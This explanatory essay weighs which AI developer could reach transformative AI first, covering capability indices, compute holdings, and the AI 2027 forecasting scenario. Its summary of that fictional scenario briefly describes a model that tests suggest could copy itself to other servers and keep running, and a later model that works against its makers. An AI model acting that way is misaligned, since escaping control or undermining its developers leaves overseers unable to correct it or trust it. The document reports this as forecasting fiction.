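# Which AI developer might reach transformative AI first, and why

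## What it means to be first, and who could be

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI that can do most of what human experts do. AI counts as *transformative* if its effect on the economy and on power is comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. The organisations most likely to build it are the *frontier developers*, which train models that are the most capable yet or close to it. Forecasters disagree about which of them will be first and whether that will matter much.

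*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. In its broad sense, AGI is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, but definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is stricter in requiring the system to outperform people rather than match them, but looser in requiring this for most work rather than nearly all of it. An AGI might have no effect on the economy for months if a company kept it locked in a data centre, and AI well short of AGI might change the economy a great deal once millions of firms use it.

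### Four ways to be first

"First" is ambiguous too. A company can be the first to train a system with a given ability, to use it inside the company (*internal deployment*), to release it, or to be recognised as having it. An invented timeline of four fictional companies shows how much the answer can depend on which meaning is used.

- In January, Alder finishes training a system that can do nearly all the work of skilled office staff. Its safety team wants eight months of tests, and until then nobody at Alder may use the system for anything else.
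- In March, Birch finishes an equally capable system, sets it to work on Birch's own AI research within the week, and tells nobody.
- In June, Cedar finishes its system and puts it on sale the same month.
- In August, Dogwood releases a similar system and gives outside evaluators free run of it. In September several governments accept the evaluators' verdict that Dogwood has built the first AGI.

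Alder trained the system first, Birch used it first, Cedar sold it first and Dogwood has the title of being first. A *lead* is the calendar time between one developer reaching a level of capability and the next developer reaching it. Its size also depends on which milestone we count. Alder leads Birch by two months if we count training, and Birch leads Cedar by three months if we count use. In those three months, Birch may have built something much better than anything on the market.

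Real companies already show smaller versions of each gap. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, so even a release can have two dates (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. The how-to site TecAdmin (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and goes only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted and to some of its corporate customers. OpenAI has an internal model that it had not released by late November. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026, in *AI*), that model already predicted text better than everything OpenAI sold, by the company's own measure.

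Recognition may be the hardest of the four to settle. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the moment of AGI. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times. If two leaders of the same company describe the threshold so differently, rivals and governments are unlikely to agree on who crossed it.

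### Which transformation comes first

AI may transform research, the economy and military power at different times, and not necessarily through the same company. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers which of these changes will come first and sketches three possible paths.

In what Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very quickly. Extremely capable systems then appear in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first spread through many industries. Growth rises, many people lose their jobs, and research of every kind speeds up with humans still involved, all before the explosion. On the remaining path, which begins with what Forethought calls epistemics, AI changes how people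 find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does anything more dramatic. Forethought also lists military and political changes that could come at various points, including more centralised control of armed forces, cheap offensive equipment such as drones, and shifts of power between states or from states to companies.

Forethought doubts that the silent path deserves the attention it gets. It argues that present systems already seem close to the kind that could drive large changes, and that technology rarely advances in a single jump, so systems short of AGI should be able to change a lot before AGI arrives. It concedes that focusing on the silent path is not clearly wrong. Forethought is concerned with what people should prepare for, but the order in which AI's effects arrive matters just as much for who wins. On the silent path, the company that first uses AI for its own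 research has the advantage, and outsiders might learn of it late. If the economy changes first, customers and data centres matter more, and a company with a slightly weaker model could still have the larger effect. If military uses come first, a government may matter more than any company.

### How a company makes a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A *training run* is one continuous computation that sets these numbers to produce or improve a model. The first phase of training, and traditionally the largest, is *pretraining*. The model receives text with the next word hidden and assigns a probability to each possible word. The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

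A model's *loss* measures the size of its errors. For a single word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 2.3 if it was one tenth. These losses are averaged over a large body of text, and a lower average is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's internal loss figures, which Parekh read as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for the unreleased model. These figures can't be used to rank companies, because each developer measures loss on its own data. They also don't capture what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers.

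Much of that reasoning ability comes from *reinforcement learning*, a later phase of training in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards what scored well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began improving 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the acceleration, but the companies have spent as if they believed they did.

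Both phases use *compute*, the amount of calculation a developer uses, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The word also covers the chips that supply it. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. The share for training after the pretraining phase was about 5 per cent in early 2024 and is projected to reach 55 per cent by late 2026, while the share for pretraining falls from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. If these outside estimates are even roughly right, a company's largest commitment of compute may no longer be a pretraining run.

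### The stages most scenarios share

Scenarios for the next few years differ on dates and winners, but most pass through the same four stages: capable agents, an automated coder, an automated researcher, and systems that outperform the best humans.

Capable agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision. They let a company sell labour as well as software, and automate much of its own routine work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* in 2026 that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. He said the laboratories then had "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents made engineers much more productive but the systems were not yet getting better on their own.

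Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested how capable such agents had become by trying to hand over its own work to them. Its staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks, with about the context a new employee would get and one attempt at each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Mantell and Stewart say that the best models did well on defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. A later round included the successors of both leaders, and again no model met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Eleven tasks at one small institute are a narrow sample, but the pattern is what the next two stages would lead one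 to expect.

An *automated coder* can do all the programming work of an AI company. With one, a company could test ideas as fast as its researchers could think of them and its chips could run them, but people would still have to choose which ideas were worth the computing time. An *automated researcher* can also choose, run and interpret experiments without human direction, and a company could run many copies of it day and night. Scenario writers express the effect as a *research speed-up*, which is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of five, a year's progress takes about ten weeks.

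Systems that surpass the best humans come last in the sequence, and the scenarios are vaguest about them. A company with such a system might design chips, medicines or weapons that no rival could match, or plan better than its competitors and regulators.

OpenAI's safety rules grade how much a model can contribute to improving AI. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's safety report, which calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model OpenAI has deployed externally to receive a High rating. This leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

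### The developers in early December 2026

The most convenient single measure of AI capability is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, giving more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no natural zero or maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress at the frontier.

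Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 174, five points above the previous record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and presents it as its new frontier model in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Parekh puts Astra's score at about 174 too. Epoch's summary of Hong's tests mentions two models at the top of the index, apparently these two, which is consistent with a near-tie but does not confirm the exact figure.

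The table also draws on TecAdmin for the November releases and on *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site ITHome, for Meta and most of the Chinese models. Two smaller developers, Mistral and Thinking Machines, represent the newcomers. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports the release of Mistral's model, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reports the release of Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini. A dash marks a missing score and does not reflect the model's quality, since Epoch needs at least four benchmark results to score a model.

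| Developer | Latest flagship or leading model | Latest ECI score | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 (reported) | Private; plans to list in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Publicly listed since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | 166, for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon | Part of Alphabet, publicly listed |
| xAI | Grok series | – | Part of SpaceX |
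| Meta | Muse Wonder | – | Publicly listed |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | – | Publicly listed |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | Start-up with outside investors |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | – (160 on the cybersecurity version only) | Listed in Hong Kong |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | – | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | – | Start-up with outside investors |
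| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Mini | – | Start-up with outside investors |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Large 4 and Inkling 2 Mini are *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Alibaba has released the weights of many earlier models, but not those of Qwen4-Max.

Other measures produce a different order at the top. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Inkling 2 Mini, a deliberately small model, scored 20. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on SemiAnalysis's test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. ITHome reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led in the third week of November on Arena, a website where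 people vote between anonymous answers, and that Fable 5.2 came seventh, though those votes measure what users like rather than what a model can do.

Three reputable rankings put three different companies first in the same month, and the lead had already changed several times that year. Like the ECI, all three rankings cover models that outsiders can test, so they provide little evidence about who is ahead inside the laboratories, where the race is decided in several of the scenarios.

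Five views about who will be first have serious defenders. Some people expect it to be the developer whose AI takes over its own research soonest, because each improvement would then speed up the next. Others expect it to be the developer with the most computing power, because ideas spread between companies but chips do not. Many observers expect no clear winner, since the leading developers have stayed within months of one another and may arrive almost together. Some think a Chinese developer, or a project that a government runs or takes over, could beat the American companies. The last group thinks today's leaders may be on the wrong technical path, in which case a newcomer with a different method could overtake them, or nobody will get there soon.

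## The case for the developer whose AI does its own research

If AI takes over part of the research at frontier developers, the developer with the best AI improves fastest, and its next model can take over more of the work. People who expect this loop to settle the race think a lead of a few months could be decisive. If AI made research 25 times faster, a three-month lead would equal more than six years of work by the company's staff alone.

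The most detailed statement of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional story accompanied by forecasts. It follows an imaginary American company called OpenBrain from 2025 to the end of 2027, and sketches what happens afterwards. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the story in April 2025.

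### OpenBrain, stage by stage

In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. It trained its public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 FLOP, fifty times as much compute as GPT-4. Its next model, Agent-1, is good at many things, but OpenBrain has concentrated on making it useful for AI research. By early 2026 Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Several competitors have matched Agent-0 by then, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1.

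Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human engineers, but its "research taste", or judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Each researcher now manages a team of AIs. OpenBrain doesn't release the model, partly because tests suggest it could copy itself to other servers and keep running there, and partly because the company would rather use it for research than sell it.

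Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce Agent-3 in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. By June, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully. In July, the other American companies release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January and lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain has the President's support. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3.

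Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Signs emerge that it is working against its makers, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5.

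The table gives the speed-up at each stage. The figure for Agent-5 comes from a companion forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Position of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Several have matched Agent-0 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Other US companies approach this level in July |
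| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | The Chinese developer, DeepCent, has a stolen copy of Agent-2 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | DeepCent is two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | DeepCent is two months behind |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 250 | DeepCent is three months behind |

These speed-ups apply only to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning compute into capable models. AI 2027 estimates that about half of past progress came from algorithms and half from more compute. The fourfold speed-up of March 2027 therefore only about doubles the overall pace of AI progress.

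OpenBrain's lead hardly grows in calendar time. The other American companies start three to nine months behind, and in July 2027 they are still about six months behind. But the lead matters more because OpenBrain gets much more done each month.

In this story, OpenBrain's lead also depends on having more chips than any rival, not just a good model. In August 2027 it controls 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, against DeepCent's 10 per cent. DeepCent is using OpenBrain's Agent-2 but advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips.

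### Why there is one leader, and why it is fictional

*AI 2027* says that it uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Giving OpenBrain a clear lead was a separate decision. On episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that they had assumed it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but they kept OpenBrain's lead because changing it would have meant changing much of the rest of the story.

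Lifland now expects a close race, and thinks he and his colleagues could have foreseen it. In his view, OpenAI was ahead mostly because it was the first to use much more compute than the others. If Lifland and his colleagues had guessed that several companies would soon have compute on that scale, they should have guessed that the race would tighten.

For much of the story, OpenBrain's best system is months ahead of anything the public can see. Lifland expects that gap to be smaller if the race is close, but he still suspects that a small lead late in the race could become lasting. Better AI makes each chip more valuable to its owner, so the leader might be able to buy chips from companies with weaker models. It might also win the government's favour, which would give it the power to crush competitors whose systems are nearly as good. Lifland presents this as an intuition and says he is unsure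 whether one company would win.

### How automation becomes a speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into implementing experiments (coding, running and monitoring them) and selecting them (having ideas, deciding what to test and interpreting the results). They expect AI to master implementation first. Examples of code are plentiful, and a computer can often check whether a program works, but checking whether an idea was worth testing is much harder.

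Kokotajlo and Lifland's first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which is more demanding than an automated coder. The company must be able to use 5 per cent of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. They estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but research as a whole only about fivefold.

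The difference arises because experiments take compute and time. To learn whether a new training method works, researchers train a very small model with it, then a larger one if the result is promising, and so on until the method is ready for the company's main training run. Faster coding doesn't make the chips any faster. Most of the fivefold gain comes from wasting less of their time, and the authors estimate it piece by piece:

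- Companies normally split their chips among several teams, because one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If coding takes almost no time, the most valuable project can have all the chips for a while. This multiplies the pace of research by 1.5 to 3.
- Cheap engineering lets researchers redesign some experiments to run on a smaller scale, for a factor of 1.2 to 2.
- AI agents catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop failing runs early, for another 1.2 to 2.
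- More elaborate experiments test several things at once, for 1.1 to 1.5.
- Copies of one system share the same blind spots, which cuts the total by up to a fifth.

Multiplied together, these come to about 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5, which they call a guess, and the story itself uses 4.

They estimate the speedup from the next milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", mainly by another method. They imagine that everyone at the company thinks and works thirty times faster but has the same chips. Each person then has one-thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, and they think this would reduce progress per hour of work to about 22 per cent of normal. Thirty times 22 per cent is roughly 7, so the company would progress about 7 times as fast as normal. Adding thirty times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and making all of them as good as the company's best researcher multiplies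 it by 2.5. A loss of diversity then roughly halves the result, leaving a speedup of 26 times.

The evidence for these numbers is thin. The 22 per cent is an extrapolation from two informal polls, one of which surveyed six AI safety researchers. The factor of 2.5 comes from asking eight acquaintances, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When the authors tried the piece-by-piece method on the superhuman researcher, they got 417. They rejected that as too high and chose 25, in line with two estimates based on surveys. They acknowledge that this casts some doubt on the fivefold figure, which came from the same method.

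To turn speed-ups into dates, they estimate how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more compute.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, unless the coder is already a superhuman researcher (15 per cent chance) | March 2027 (assumed) |
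| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| AI researcher vastly better than any human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, much better than the best human at every mental task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Four years of human work would take about ten months at a constant speed-up of 5. In the simulation, the speed-up climbs towards 25 as the work proceeds, and the median wait falls to less than four months. But the forecast's 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, which allows for a leader that pulls far ahead within months or one that stalls for decades.

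The group has since built a new model, in which discoveries get harder as research goes on. Lifland explained to Filan that two quantities largely determine whether progress keeps accelerating. Suppose that making AI software ten times more efficient requires 10^β times as much accumulated research, and that the better AI then does 10^M times as much effective research. If M is larger than β, research capacity grows faster than the difficulty, and each tenfold improvement takes less time than the last. With invented values of 1 for β and 2 for M, each step takes a tenth as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, each step takes ten times as long.

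Lifland thinks a very fast acceleration would come mostly from better research taste. As he recalls, unlimited coding labour gives only about a 15-fold speed-up in the new model, because the company still has the same chips and the same judgement about how to use them. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable. If he is right, the company whose AI first becomes good at choosing experiments would have a bigger advantage than one whose AI merely writes all the code.

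### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, estimates that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best model scored 74.5 per cent, below the 85 per cent predicted for mid-2025. The review also puts the best American companies within two months of one another, compared with a predicted gap of three to nine months.

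In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent of the story's pace, depending on the measures counted and the averaging method. At 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions. When they published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) reports that he moved his forecast slightly later the following month in response to feedback. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had.

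Much of that delay came from correcting an error in the mechanism this view depends on. The original model treated a doubling of research productivity as a lasting doubling of the pace of software progress. Lifland told Filan that this ignored diminishing returns. A highly productive AI would make fast progress if someone sent it back to today, when many easy discoveries remain, but could make slow progress once it had made those discoveries.

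Then the dates began to move closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the project had three ways of estimating the date, extrapolating from the length of tasks AI could complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and how much AI speeds up that company's programmers.

The group prefers the last of these. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected the gain to double every five months and equated an automated coder with a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after a correction, the date becomes November 2027.

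Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may have been biased without noticing. They also say that Lifland had seen the simple model's output before he set his inputs.

Three months later the forecasts changed again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before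 2029 at 50 per cent. All of them now think one will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Some close observers consider this an overreaction. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that OpenAI's systems handle much shorter tasks in real work at the company than forecasts like *AI 2027* imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if models are improving quickly but still struggle with long, messy projects. That would weaken the case for expecting a company to hand its research over to AI next year.

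### Which companies this view favours

Anthropic has the best public evidence in its favour. Coding has been central to its business. By September 2025, its programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million, according to a company statement quoted by the AI Futures Project. The company's own researchers can also use the agent to write experiments. When Anthropic surveyed its staff, their estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, though the AI Futures Project suspects that employees overestimate the effect.

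METR's finding strengthens the case but does not show that Anthropic is ahead. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic over several months with deep access to the company. The results would not show whether a rival was speeding up just as much.

OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which closely matches the stage at which OpenBrain begins to pull away from its rivals. The target is later than the AI Futures Project's newest forecast, and it is better evidence of the company's priorities than of its progress. OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for its ability to contribute to AI research, which is firmer evidence of progress, though the rating is the company's own assessment.

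Google is trying to do the same. The blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which is well short of AI doing the research alone.

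### Too many steps

A story as specific as *AI 2027* is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If its outcome depended on ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all ten happening would be only 11 per cent. Details may make the story more convincing to readers, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written.

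Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this and present the story as "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo and Lifland said at its launch that they hoped it would "rhyme with reality". Lifland told Filan that the team tried to choose the likeliest answer to the most important questions, such as how involved the government would become, then had to fill in particulars that they knew were improbable. He recalls giving the specific goals that the story's AIs develop a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He thinks the detail is worthwhile because a vague forecast, though more likely to be true, gives other people less to disagree with or build on.

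Choosing the most likely event at every point would not make a scenario realistic either. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, yet there is about a two-in-three chance that it happens at least once in three years. The real future will also contain improbable events, though probably different ones from those in the scenario.

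This defence works well for details that could change without affecting who wins, such as the committee's 6–4 vote, but less well for the steps on which OpenBrain's victory depends. The company has to start with a useful lead, its AI has to speed up research greatly with a limited supply of chips, its rivals must fail to catch up, and it must not stop. By the authors' own grading, real companies have not had the lead that OpenBrain starts with. Lifland keeps the idea that AI speeds up AI research but drops the assumption of a single leader. This makes the theory more plausible, but it no longer predicts which of several closely matched companies would win.

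## The case for the developer with the most computing power

When several companies have similar models, the one with the most computing power can run more experiments, train larger models and put more copies of its AI to work. Some people therefore expect that company to reach transformative AI first. They argue that methods spread quickly, perhaps within weeks, because researchers change jobs, read each other's papers and study the models that rivals sell. Computing power is harder to acquire, because a data centre needs money, land, electricity and chips that another company may already have ordered.

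Pejic (2026) writes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that "cash often translates linearly to model quality", but offers no measurements. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) measures how much of the improvement in language models comes from each of four sources: larger scale, methods shared across the industry, methods private to one developer, and differences between individual models. It finds that some developers have effective private methods, but that these do less to advance the frontier than to make small models perform well for their size.

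The link between compute and model quality supports the case for the developer with the most computing power, with two reservations. Investors give money to companies whose models are already good, so the link does not prove that the compute came first. Data on the newest models is also scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that people outside the companies know little about the training compute of closed models since early 2025.

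### From chips to a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in use × duration

The share in use is always below 100 per cent because chips have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and sometimes stand idle after a fault. Suppose a site with one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, trains a single model for 100 days.

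- **Number of chips.** Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supplied about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 920,000 per gigawatt. This allows for servers, networks and cooling, which roughly double the power that the chips alone need.
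- **Speed per chip.** Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind that Epoch uses for its comparison.
- **Share in use.** We will assume 30 per cent.
- **Duration.** 100 days is 8.64 million seconds.

Multiplying these gives about 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, which is nearly five times the compute of Agent-0 in *AI 2027* and about 240 times that of GPT-4. Using more precise 16-bit arithmetic would halve the H100's speed, and therefore the total. Newer chips would raise the total, since they do more work per watt than the mix OpenAI had in 2025.

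A company could also reach the same total with half the chips in 200 days, but its model would arrive more than three months later. In a close race, it would rather have more chips, but they are expensive. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $30–50 billion.

### What else needs the chips

A company with one gigawatt in total could not realistically make that run, because it would have to cut off its customers and stop its experiments for 100 days.

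The best published breakdown of a developer's compute spending comes from the S-1, the document Anthropic filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of this, or 27 per cent, on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. At least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, which the filing doesn't report separately. A year earlier, these three uses made up at least 52 per cent of compute spending.

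OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even the research half mostly goes to work other than the run that produces the finished model, such as testing methods at smaller scales. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. This matches an earlier estimate for OpenAI, though three companies are a small sample.

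These shares greatly affect the size of the main run. If our one-gigawatt company gives two-thirds of its compute to research and a third of that to its main run, the run shrinks from 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^27. A rival with half the chips could match it by devoting twice the share to its main run. But Anthropic says that its customers want more than it can supply, so every chip it reserves for research reduces its sales.

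### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch's estimates for December 2025 are the latest that compare the five American developers with the most compute on the same basis. They cover the compute each developer uses, whoever owns it.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
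| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own, with some rented |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

Google would be far ahead if the table counted the compute each developer owns. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share is TPUs, chips it designs itself. The other big cloud companies depend mainly on Nvidia. But about half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, which has outside customers, and some of the rest runs services such as recommendations. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind gets slightly under half of Google's total.

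TPU production is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire supply about nine months earlier. Not all of this helps Google's own models, because Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity from Broadcom for about $161 billion.

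Meta also owns much more computing power than its AI laboratory uses. It had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but outsiders estimated in the middle of that year that it used about half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users.

xAI's parent company, SpaceX, has what Epoch calls the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity on 30 September 2026 (Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026)), nearly as much as OpenAI had used at the end of 2025. It expects to reach about 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and to add 10 more in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown thinks that would be extremely hard even with enough money, because SpaceX would have to find the land, power and chips within a year. OpenAI has forecast that it will have a "low double-digit"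 number of gigawatts in 2027.

### Who can pay for more

Google and Meta can draw on large, profitable businesses, but their spending is reaching the limits of what those businesses earn. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. All of them except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, which Google had never done before in its 22 years as a listed company. Much of this money pays for data centres that other developers will rent, so the total doesn't show how much each company spends on its own AI.

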